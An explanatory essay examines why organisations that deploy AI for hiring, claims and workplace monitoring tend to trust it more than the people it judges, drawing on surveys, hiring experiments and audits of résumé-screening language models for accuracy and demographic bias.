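# Unequal trust in AI between the organisations that deploy it and the people it judges

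## The parties to an automated decision and what each of them trusts

Employers, insurers and many other organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to hire, which claims to pay and which employees to discipline. The managers who buy these systems often trust them more than the applicants, customers and workers being judged do. This difference matters because organisations largely decide for themselves how closely to check their software, and those that trust it more see less reason to check it.

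In an invented case, Carol Whitlock, a payroll clerk, applies for a job at a chain of garden centres. The chain has 340 applications for the post, and its screening software sorts them into green, amber and red. Carol's CV has two columns, which the software misreads. It records the job she has held since 2019 as having ended that year, and scores her red. A recruiter reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, glances down the red list and rejects everybody on it. Carol gets a rejection email the next morning.

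Four parties took part in this decision or were affected by it. The vendor is the company that built and sold the software. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or shape decisions about people, in this case the garden-centre chain. The reviewer is the person the deployer employs to check or approve the system's outputs, here the recruiter. The affected person is Carol, though the term also covers customers, patients and employees. If she would have done the job well, this was a false rejection, meaning that the chain turned down someone it should have accepted.

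Which of them made the decision is disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the vendor Workday told a federal court in California in November 2026 that it "made none of the decisions" over which rejected applicants are suing. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and Workday argued that each customer switches on and configures the challenged features and that the customer's own recruiters decide whom to reject. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a manager who, like Carol's recruiter, only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. It classes those rejections as decisions by the software alone. Applicants can seldom tell whether the software or a person rejected them. Workday pointed out that the people suing it describe the same rejection or silence from 112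 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

### What the software does

Hiring software can screen CVs, score suitability, run online assessments and analyse behaviour, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026). Of the three Workday features at issue in the lawsuit, one compares a CV with the job posting, one measures how well an application matches the employer's specification, and one brings up past applicants for recruiters to consider. A ranking tool can end an application without a formal rejection, since a recruiter who stops reading at the fiftieth name has in effect turned down everyone below it. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers, that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions in which no human plays a meaningful part.

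Claims software extracts facts from a form, a set of photographs or a medical file and compares them with the policy and with past claims. The output may be an estimate of the payment due, a fraud score or a recommendation to refuse. An insurer can let the system pay simple claims and send the rest to a claims handler. In a customer chatbot, a language model writes a reply to the customer's question, often drawing on the company's help pages and the customer's account. A chatbot's decisions are easy to miss. If a passenger reads in the chat window that her fare is not refundable, she may never ask for the refund, and the airline will then have no record of a refusal.

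Depending on the job, workplace monitoring software may log an employee's keystrokes, open programs, phone calls, location or video from the cab of a van, and turn the log into a productivity score or an alert to a manager. The employee may know something the log leaves out, for instance that she stopped typing because she was talking to a client. In disputes about monitoring, the software's record therefore tends to conflict with the employee's own account.

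### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A widely used definition from management research describes trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). The trusting party is willing because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so someone can be willing to take a risk and never take it.

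Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it. A recruiter who thinks the scores are worthless but has to clear 340 applications by Friday relies on the software without trusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, makes the same distinction and allows that a person may have to rely on a system she does not trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) likewise treats reliance as something that can follow trust but need not.

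The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted, not an attitude. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes trust as warranted when it accurately reflects how trustworthy the technology is. By that definition, calling a deployer overconfident means that it trusts the system more than the system merits.

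Some philosophers would object to saying that anyone trusts an AI system. Mayer and colleagues themselves limited their definition to parties that seem to act by choice. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that trust requires goodwill or an obligation on the other side. A burglar may rely on a homeowner leaving at nine every Monday without trusting her. Since software can have neither goodwill nor obligations, Hatherley concludes that "trustworthy AI" can only mean reliable AI. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, hold that people can trust AI systems. On their account, a person does so when she accepts a risk in the belief that the system will keep to some stated contract, such as scoring accurately.

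The dispute is partly about words, and the broader usage is practical here because surveys ask people whether they "trust AI" and people answer. But Hatherley's objection exposes a problem with those answers. Software can have ability, but only the people behind it can have benevolence or integrity. When the garden-centre chain's managers say they trust the screening tool, they are probably thinking of its ability, while Carol may be thinking of the chain. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and noted that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI systems themselves. Part of any measured difference in trust may therefore come from two groups judging different things.

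Asking whether Carol trusts the software raises a further problem, because nobody offered her an alternative. Jacovi and colleagues speak of a loan applicant's trust only if the applicant has a choice about using the model, and *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) observes that many people subject to AI have little choice, voice or recourse. Defining trust as willingness avoids this problem, because one can still ask whether Carol would let the software score her if a human reader were available at no extra trouble.

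### When the harm falls on someone else

It is harder to say whether the garden-centre chain trusts the software. If trust means accepting exposure to harm, the chain may not, because the harm of a false rejection falls on Carol. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk to the truster, and their example of credit scoring shows how the risks divide. Both the loan officer and the applicant depend on the same score, but the loan officer loses if the applicant later defaults, while the applicant loses if the lender refuses her a loan she deserves or overcharges her for it.

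The deployer arguably always risks something, but how much it risks from harm to others depends on how likely that harm is to come back to it. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a truster risks the other party's failing to do what she depends on it to do, and the chain did want a good payroll clerk and missed one. Harm to others can also come back to the truster. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a supervisor who gives an important account to an employee "risks repercussions" if the employee mishandles it. Carol's rejection could similarly lead to a lawsuit or a bad story in the press. Neither kind of harm is likely to reach the chain here, because it will not find out what kind of clerk Carol would have been, and she has no idea that there is anything to sue about.

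Whether the chain trusts the software seems to depend on the type of error. It trusts the software not to recommend bad hires, because they would cost the chain money. For false rejections, the chain mostly just relies on the software. An executive who reports high trust in a hiring tool may therefore mean, perhaps correctly, that the tool serves the company well, while applicants have good reason to distrust it.

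This also limits what anyone can infer from a deployer's conduct. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, and they counted monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk. A deployer that never checks its software may be overconfident in it, or may be indifferent because it perceives so little risk that even modest trust is enough. An outside observer would see the same neglect in both cases.

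### Two meanings of "trusts AI more"

A deployer can "trust AI more" in two senses. The first is the trust gap, where the deployer trusts the system more than the affected people do. The second is deference to the record, where the deployer trusts the system more than it trusts the person, and so believes the output over her own account.

Suppose Carol phones the chain and explains that she never left her job. The trust gap is wide, because the recruiter trusts the software highly and Carol now has little trust in it. But the recruiter takes her word instead of deferring to the record, corrects the date and puts her application back in the pile.

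Suppose a delivery firm fits its vans with cameras that flag drivers for using a phone. Managers and drivers agree that the cameras are right about nine times in ten, so there is no trust gap. A flagged driver says he was scratching his ear. His manager believes the camera because he thinks drivers in trouble tell the truth less than nine times in ten, so equal trust in the cameras does not help the driver. A manager who trusted the cameras less than the drivers do could still side with the camera if he trusted the drivers even less.

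### Who checks, and who pays for it

Oversight means checking individual AI decisions before or soon after they take effect. The deployer starts it and pays for it, mostly for the reviewer's time. An audit systematically tests how a system performs across many decisions. The deployer or the vendor usually commissions and pays for it, sometimes because a law requires it, though regulators and outside researchers also run audits at their own expense. Contesting a decision means challenging it by complaint, appeal or lawsuit. The affected person has to start the challenge and spend her own time, and perhaps money on legal fees, before the deployer pays to respond.

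The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that British data protection law largely prohibited decisions made solely by automated means until 5 February 2026, and now permits them subject to safeguards and a right to challenge. Rubber-stamping a decision does not count as human involvement, because the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome. The right to challenge is hard for Carol to use because she knows the correct date but does not know that the software got it wrong. The chain has the wrong date on file and no reason to doubt it.

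Three ideas from economics help explain who takes care in a situation like this. The first is the externality, a cost that a decision imposes on someone who had no say in it. Suppose the new job would have paid Carol £4,000 a year more than her present one, and she needs a year to find another as good. The chain hires the next candidate, who needs £200 of extra training. The mistake costs £4,200 in total, and the chain's borne share, the fraction of that total the deployer pays, is about 5%.

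Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss, as when a fully insured driver stops locking the car. A deployer whose contract obliges the vendor to pay any discrimination damages has less reason to test the tool. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but their interests differ and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The chain cannot watch its recruiter read each application, and it knows less than the vendor about how the software was built. The recruiter and the vendor both work for the chain, at least on paper, while nobody in the arrangement works for Carol.

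A recruiter who rejects good applications puts her own reputation at risk, which gives her a reason to read carefully. Replacing her with a scoring model removes that reason, because the model has no reputation to lose. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, which concerns AI agents that run scientific computing jobs, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that the people and institutions around a system bear the consequences of its errors. The threat of liability can affect a model's outputs only through what the organisation does beforehand, and that depends heavily on whether the organisation expects to be held liable.

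### The argument in outline

These pieces fit together into an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Deployers trust the AI systems they use more than the affected people do.
2. Deployers trust those systems more than their own evidence warrants.
3. Errors cost deployers little.
4. Few affected people contest the results.
5. Therefore deployers oversee and audit their systems too little.

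"Too little" means less than a deployer would do if it bore all the consequences of the errors. Premise 1 alone does not show that the deployer is mistaken, since the garden-centre chain may have seen a year of results that Carol has not. Premise 2 is needed to show that the deployer has made a mistake and does not merely hold a different opinion. Public distrust also varies with how the AI is used. People surveyed by the ICO were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs but warier of online behavioural assessments.

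Premise 3 could support the conclusion without the first two. A deployer with a perfectly accurate view of its software would still check too little if it bore only 5% of the loss from a false rejection. Premise 4 matters because complaints make errors more expensive for the deployer and are one of the few ways it learns of them.

The obvious objection to premise 3 is that a company which keeps turning away good applicants ends up with worse staff than its competitors, and an insurer that refuses valid claims may lose customers. If those losses are large and the deployer notices them, it has its own reasons to check the software, and only overconfidence would stop it. Better evidence about the software's mistakes might then be enough to change its behaviour. If the losses are small, a deployer could accept all of that evidence and carry on as before.

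## How much more deployers trust AI than the people it judges

Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports in its headline that 70% of hiring managers trust AI to make faster and better hiring decisions, while only 8% of job seekers call it fair. The two groups answered different questions, so the 62-point gap means very little and does not prove premise 1. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 4,136 people in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Germany, but both percentages describe only the American respondents, who were 446 hiring managers and 1,200 job seekers according to the breakdown in Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026).

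### What the hiring surveys asked

The 70% are managers who say that AI helps them make faster and better hiring decisions "with fewer recruiter resources". That statement combines speed, quality and cost, so a manager who has noticed only the speed might well agree with it. The word "trust" comes from the headline. The 8% are job seekers who believe that AI makes hiring fairer, which excludes anyone who thinks it is only as fair as a recruiter. Another 35% think it has shifted bias from humans to algorithms, and 18% think it has amplified bias. If each person gave one answer, about 39% said something else, perhaps that AI makes no difference.

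The two sets of answers are compatible. Carol could accept that the screening software saved the garden-centre chain a week of reading, and a manager there could doubt that it made the hiring any fairer. Greenhouse's release gives no figure for managers' views on fairness.

Greenhouse asked recruiters, who are also part of the deploying organisation, how confident they were that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates, which is closer to what worries applicants. Only 21% of the American recruiters were very confident. A quarter had no confidence in their AI systems, and 8% said they had no idea what their algorithms prioritise. Gartner (2025), a firm that sells research and advice to human resources departments, surveyed 2,918 job candidates in the first quarter of 2025 and found that 26% trusted AI to evaluate them fairly. The comparison is loose, since "very confident" is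 a stricter test than "trust" and Greenhouse had only 219 recruiters. Still, recruiters and candidates seem to have similar levels of trust that the software treats applicants properly. Any wide gap in hiring is probably between applicants and the managers who receive the shortlist.

Pollsters with less commercial interest in AI hiring report similar wariness among applicants. In 2023 the American pollster Pew Research Center found that most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and that about two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites both results. British figures are milder. The recruitment firm Omni RMS surveyed 739 candidates in 2026 and found that 42% trusted human-led recruitment more than recruitment involving AI,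 while 46% expected AI to improve recruitment over the next few years, according to Onrec's *Rise of AI in Recruitment Creating Trust Gap Between Employers and Jobseekers*.

The largest study with some independence is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, paid for part of the work, but a University of Melbourne team ran it. The team asked "How willing are you to trust AI", followed by a particular use, which is close to the definition of trust as willingness. For AI in human resources, 42% were willing, 39% were unwilling and 19% were neither. That is far more trust than Greenhouse's 8% would suggest, but trust varied between countries. Across all uses of AI, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing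 to trust it, against 39% in advanced economies, where most of the other surveys took place.

### Customers

Customer surveys mostly measure comfort with AI. Qualtrics' *How to close the AI trust gap among customers and employees* (2026) reports that 48% of consumers are comfortable with AI, up from 43% in 2025 but below the 54% recorded in 2024. Only 29% trust organisations to use AI responsibly. Qualtrics sells software for surveying customers and employees, so it profits when companies worry about what those people think.

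People's comfort with AI depends heavily on the task. *AI Adoption Is Stalling* (Walker, 2026), a customer-service trade article, cites research by the automation company Workato in which only 24% of people felt comfortable with AI handling complex matters such as complaints and policy decisions. Walker thinks customers will accept AI for resetting a password or tracking a parcel but refuse it for a billing dispute. The article also cites a Gartner finding, without giving its date, that 64% of customers would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service at all.

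None of this measures a gap in trust, because nobody asked the companies the same questions. An airline's head of customer service may trust the airline's chatbot a great deal with lost-luggage forms and not at all with refunds, as many of her passengers do, or she may trust it with both.

### The same question for both sides

In April 2026 Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans about corporate behaviour, put the same questions to 105 corporate executives and board members, 102 institutional investors and 1,000 American adults. *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 90% of the corporate leaders expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, as did 76% of the investors and 70% of the public. The gap between leaders and the public had narrowed to 20 points from 35 in autumn 2025, and nearly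 all of the change came from the public, whose figure rose from 58%. The April gap was wider on workers' productivity, which 96% of the leaders and 56% of the public expected AI to help.

Here it is valid to subtract one figure from the other, but the difference measures optimism about AI in general. Someone can expect AI to benefit society and still not want it to read her CV. The sample of 105 leaders is also small, and they may not be typical of executives, since Just Capital recruited them through a firm that supplies experts for interviews.

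The wording of a question can affect the result more than which group answers it. Walker cites a *New York Times* survey, also from 2026, in which fewer than one in five Americans called AI mostly good for society and more than a third called it mostly bad. In Just Capital's survey, 70% of the same public expected a net positive. The five-year horizon probably explains some of this difference, and the choice of answers some of the rest. But the two results differ by about 50 points, more than twice the gap between leaders and the public on Just Capital's question. A gap between one company's survey of executives and another's survey of applicants could easily be due entirely to phrasing.

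The starkest workplace result comes from WalkMe (2026), a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. It found that 61% of executives trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9% of workers. WalkMe says the two groups came from the same companies, which rules out better software at the executives' firms as an explanation. WalkMe, which Fortune (2026) identifies as a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells a product that guides employees through the programs their employer has bought.

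The 52-point difference comes from matched groups, but it concerns tools that employees use in their own jobs. According to MSP Channel's *The growing fault line*, 54% of the workers had avoided AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the task by hand. Workers who distrust an AI assistant have usually seen what it produces, but they have much less evidence to judge by when software scores their keystrokes. WalkMe also has an interest in the result, since it sells a way to overcome employees' reluctance to use new software.

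Gillespie and colleagues found that about 53% of employees were willing to trust AI for their work, either by relying on its output or by sharing information with it, compared with WalkMe's 9%. Some of the difference must come from WalkMe's phrase "complex, business-critical decisions", which sets a much higher bar. As in WalkMe's results, managers were more willing to trust AI at work than people in other occupations. Gillespie and colleagues also found that managers used AI more, and that trust in AI at work was associated with greater use, training and knowledge. Part of the gap between managers and staff may therefore reflect how often they use AI.

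### An experiment with workers and managers

Survey answers cost the respondent nothing. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, gave people in both roles a choice between a human and an algorithm, with money at stake. Through the online panel Prolific, they recruited 744 Americans to act as workers and 754 to act as managers. Each worker spent two minutes on pattern puzzles, two minutes counting zeros in grids and two minutes on a "job task" that mixed the two. Either a manager or an algorithm would then compare two workers, knowing their gender and their scores on the puzzles and the counting, and hire the one who seemed likelier to do well at the job task. The algorithm consisted of one equation:

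*predicted job score = 2.6 + 0.33 × puzzle score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.34 if the worker is male*

Men receive a deduction because women did somewhat better at the job task than men with the same earlier scores. Workers received an extra 50 pence if they were hired, and they chose in advance whether a manager or the algorithm would decide. Managers made 20 hiring decisions, knowing that one, picked at random, would earn them £2 if it was right. They then chose whether to let the algorithm's decisions replace their own.

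Among the workers, 46.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 34.1% of the managers. This gap of nearly 13 points runs in the opposite direction from premise 1, and with about 250 people in each group, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The managers' reluctance cost many of them money, because the algorithm hired the better worker 67% of the time and the managers only 56%. When the experimenters told managers how many of their 20 hires had been right, the share who chose the algorithm rose to 49.8%, and the effect was strongest among those who had overrated themselves. Showing people the equation made no significant difference in either role.

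Workers in the experiment compared the algorithm with a stranger, while managers compared it with themselves, and many people think well of their own judgement. The executive who buys screening software for the garden-centre chain is replacing her recruiter's judgement, not her own, so the managers resemble the recruiter more than the executive. Greenhouse's recruiters also had doubts.

Selection may explain some of the conflict between the experiment and the surveys. An organisation that doubts an algorithm can decline to buy it, so it never becomes a deployer. The experiment included people who would have declined. Deployers could therefore trust their systems more than applicants do even if managers in general are no more trusting than anyone else.

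The setting was also artificial, as Dargnies and colleagues acknowledge. Puzzle scores predict performance on more puzzles unusually well, and the managers had no hiring experience. The experiment shows that being the one who hires is not enough to make a person trust a hiring algorithm, but it does not show that real deployers trust AI less than real applicants do.

### Deployers who doubt and applicants who prefer the machine

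Some deployers doubt the systems they already run. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries for SAS, a company that sells data analysis and AI software. Nearly 90% said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, played a role in decisions at their organisation, but only 66% said they trusted such agents. Even if none of the respondents without agents trusted them, close to a quarter of all respondents must work somewhere that lets agents influence decisions and yet not have said they trust them.

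Trust also depends on the type of AI. An earlier SAS survey, *Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards*, found that 48% of respondents had "complete trust" in generative AI, which writes text and makes images, but 18% had it in traditional AI. This is odd, because traditional AI has a longer track record. In the software industry, "traditional AI" usually means models that turn records into a score or a category, including many of the systems that rank applicants or flag claims for fraud. An executive's enthusiasm for a chatbot that drafts her emails is therefore weak evidence that she trusts her company's fraud scores.

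Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, in which 88% agreed that qualified job candidates are screened out because their CVs do not match the job description exactly. Yet among the executives whose companies had a system for managing recruitment, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applications. If these executives trust such systems, they apparently do not trust them to avoid rejecting qualified candidates.

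Some people, however, would rather have a machine judge them. When Dargnies and colleagues repeated their experiment with an algorithm that ignored gender, while the managers could still see it, the share of workers who chose the algorithm rose from 46.7% to 59.1%. Workers expected the managers to favour men more than the algorithm would. They guessed that, from an equal pool of men and women, men would make up 56% of the managers' hires and 52% of the algorithm's. Workers who thought well of their own performance were also more likely to choose the algorithm, presumably because they expected it to detect good performance.

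*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) cites studies in which women's preference for AI was stronger among those who had experienced discrimination at work or believed that AI could reduce bias, and another in which it was stronger when the human alternative was a man. For such applicants the trust gap could disappear or reverse, but they do not seem to be typical. In the paper's own experiment, both women and men applied somewhat less often when a language model alone would evaluate them.

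Applicants' preferences are also a poor guide to their interests, and some people who distrust hiring software would do better under it. In Dargnies and colleagues' experiment, only about half of the workers picked the evaluator more likely to hire them, roughly the share expected by chance.

### Distrust of the software and distrust of the company

Carol may distrust the software, the garden-centre chain or both. A more accurate model could reassure someone who doubts the software, but it would do little for someone who suspects that the employer doesn't care whom it turns away.

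Several surveys suggest that the organisation using AI matters a great deal to whether people trust it. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of trust in AI, the strongest predictor by far was a combined measure of belief that existing laws and safeguards are adequate and that institutions will develop and use AI in the public's interest. Its coefficient, which measures how strongly it moves with trust when the other factors stay fixed, was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge and training, and −0.08 for perceived risks. The combined measure does not separate distrust of companies from distrust of regulators. Causation could also run in either direction, since a person who already likes AI may think better of the firms that use it.

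Qualtrics found a similar pattern among employees, who rated their senior leaders on three qualities nearly identical to Mayer and colleagues' ability, integrity and benevolence. Seventy per cent said their leaders were competent and 67% said they had integrity, but only 55% thought they looked beyond short-term profit. An employee who doubts that they do can believe that a monitoring system works perfectly and distrust it for that reason, because she suspects the company will use it against her. Distrust of AI can also extend to the employer. In Gartner's survey, a quarter of candidates said they trusted employers less if those employers used AI to evaluate them.

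But distrust of companies cannot be the whole explanation. If Carol distrusted only the chain, having its own recruiter make the decision would not comfort her, since he works for the same people. Yet applicants care a good deal about having a human decide. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the outset, an appeal or an independent bias audit. Because each feature varied separately, the experimenters could measure how much each one raised the chance that people would choose a system.

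| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI screening or advising | 27.2 points |
| A rejected applicant can get a human review | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The applicant receives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
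| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

These job seekers thus valued bringing in a human about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. In Wang and colleagues' most direct test of whether job seekers wanted the human to catch mistakes, participants valued the right to a human review almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If catching mistakes were the reason, the review should have been worth more to them at the higher error rate. They may have assumed that the review would not work very well, as the experimenters told them nothing about its quality. Or people may want the right to be heard whatever the error rate. The choices were hypothetical, so they do not show what an applicant who needs a job would give up for a human reader.

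Applicants do not seem to want the software removed. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees what mix of human and AI they would find most acceptable in managerial decisions, including hiring, promotion and pay. 45% chose three-quarters human and one-quarter AI, and another 29% preferred an even split. Only 14% wanted humans alone, fewer than many of the trust figures would suggest, and just 2% wanted AI alone. Most of them accept AI when a person really makes the decision, but the ICO suspects that many recruiters who use automation do not provide such a person.

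Deployers and applicants can disagree about AI even when both are right about its accuracy. A manager who trusts an AI ranking because it is right 90% of the time and an applicant who objects because nobody is responsible for the ranking may agree on its error rate. Better evidence of accuracy would not close that part of the gap in trust. To separate distrust of the system more cleanly from distrust of the organisation using it, researchers would need an experiment that shows people the same system used by organisations they trust and by organisations they do not.

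### The size of the gap in each setting

In hiring, premise 1 probably holds for managers and executives, but the size of the gap is a rough guess. On Just Capital's matched questions, company leaders were 20 points above the public on society and 40 points above on productivity. A gap in that range is plausible between managers and applicants too, though nobody has measured it, and it is well below the 62 points a reader might infer from Greenhouse's headline. The gap between recruiters and applicants may be close to zero, because recruiters see the software's odder rankings every day, while managers mostly see that the shortlist arrives on time. Managers and executives also usually have more say than recruiters over how much checking the company pays for, so their trust matters more to the argument.

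Customers' trust in chatbots is low for complaints and probably adequate for routine requests. No one can measure the gap without matching figures from the companies that run the chatbots, and a single number would hide the difference between tracking a parcel and disputing a bill. The gap in insurance is even less clear. None of the surveys here covered insurers' or policyholders' views of software that assesses claims. Gillespie and colleagues found that 52% of people were willing to trust AI in healthcare, more than for any other use in their survey, and attributed this partly to the direct benefit of better diagnosis and treatment. A patient might welcome an AI that reads her scan but object to one that decides whether her insurer will pay for it.

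For employees, WalkMe's 52 points is the widest gap measured with a matched question, but it concerns AI as a tool. No comparable figure exists for AI that monitors people at work. That gap could be larger, since few employees would choose to have software score them. It could also be small, since drivers and managers who review the same van-camera footage for a year may largely agree on how often the camera is wrong, even if they still disagree about whether to believe the driver or the camera in a particular case.

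## Whether deployers' confidence is justified, and why their mistakes stay hidden

Premise 2 is that deployers trust their AI systems more than their own evidence warrants. Some of the best evidence against it comes from a recruitment firm that tried an AI interviewer against the expectations of many of its recruiters.

### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, describe a field experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. Human recruiters interviewed one group, an AI voice agent interviewed another, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that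 it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and analytical skills test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| still had the job a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

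The AI interviews thus put 8 more people per 1,000 applicants into a job that lasted at least a month, a rise of 17%. In both groups, about 82% of those who started work were still there a month later, whereas if the employer had lowered its standards, more new staff would be expected to leave early. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. The human-led interviews had apparently led recruiters to reject some people who would have done the job well.

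A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the AI covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, while the recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. But the AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine.

After the experiment, Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, and 173 replied. For job offers, 36% expected the AI group to do worse and 15% expected it to do better. For retention, the figures were 48% and 13%. In addition, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be lower in quality. Most of these recruiters had already reviewed interviews conducted by the AI. Among those who had reviewed at least 25 AI interviews and 25 human ones, 69% had made offers at a higher rate after the AI's interviews. The recruiters had trusted the AI too little, and working with it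 had not changed that, perhaps because one extra offer per hundred applicants is hard to notice.

Of the applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this apparent contradiction of premise 1, because the AI could interview them straight away. They also knew that a human would make the decision, and the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued human decisions highly. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, so an employer can learn something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens when firms use that information. In their model, the firms hire better, and weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

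This success may not extend to other hiring software. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that the experiment covers only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Jabarian also accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, although the firm had no part in the analysis. The most important limit is that the AI collected information and people judged it. The garden-centre chain's software rejected Carol before anyone had spoken to her, so the AI interviewer's success is weak evidence for a tool like that.

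Older research also gives some support to deployers' confidence in their tools' judgment. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that linked managers' overruling of a hiring test's recommendations to shorter employee tenure. That fits Dargnies and colleagues' experiment, in which a simple equation outperformed the managers. But deployers can still overestimate a tool that is better than the recruiter it replaces.

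### How language models judge résumés

Many employers now screen applications with large language models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models can pick the better-qualified applicant. Real hiring records don't show for certain which applicant was better, so the researchers created résumés for 186 job descriptions. For each one, they generated a résumé that met the requirements, then made weaker versions by deleting one, two or three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding preferred ones.

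When the two résumés in a pair differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the stronger one in 83% to 90% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% to 93%, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, did so in 50% to 59%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one at least 98% of the time. Newer models have replaced these two and probably do better, though a vendor may use a cheaper model.

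Refusals to choose made up 93% of the typical model's errors. A refusal is fairly harmless if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but many hiring systems have to produce a ranking and cannot abstain. Scores were also about 9 points lower on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés posted online. When two applicants were equally qualified, most models still picked one more than 10% of the time, occasionally citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

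Other audits have looked for demographic bias, and their results conflict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs who differed only in their names. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Human employers showed a similar gap in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

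None of the 13 later models in Gao and colleagues' audit significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

Keita and colleagues found a bias towards men in a different task. They added names, pronouns, affiliations and typically male or female descriptions, such as "decisive" or "empathetic", to 2,484 anonymous résumés, and asked five mostly older models what salary each applicant should expect. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The descriptions caused part of this difference. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but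 in only one of the four when they played a senior expert.

A DeepSeek model favoured women for phone interviews in Gao and colleagues' audit, but a DeepSeek model gave men higher salaries in Keita and colleagues' audit. An employer that finds no bias against women in its shortlists therefore cannot assume there is none in the pay its software suggests.

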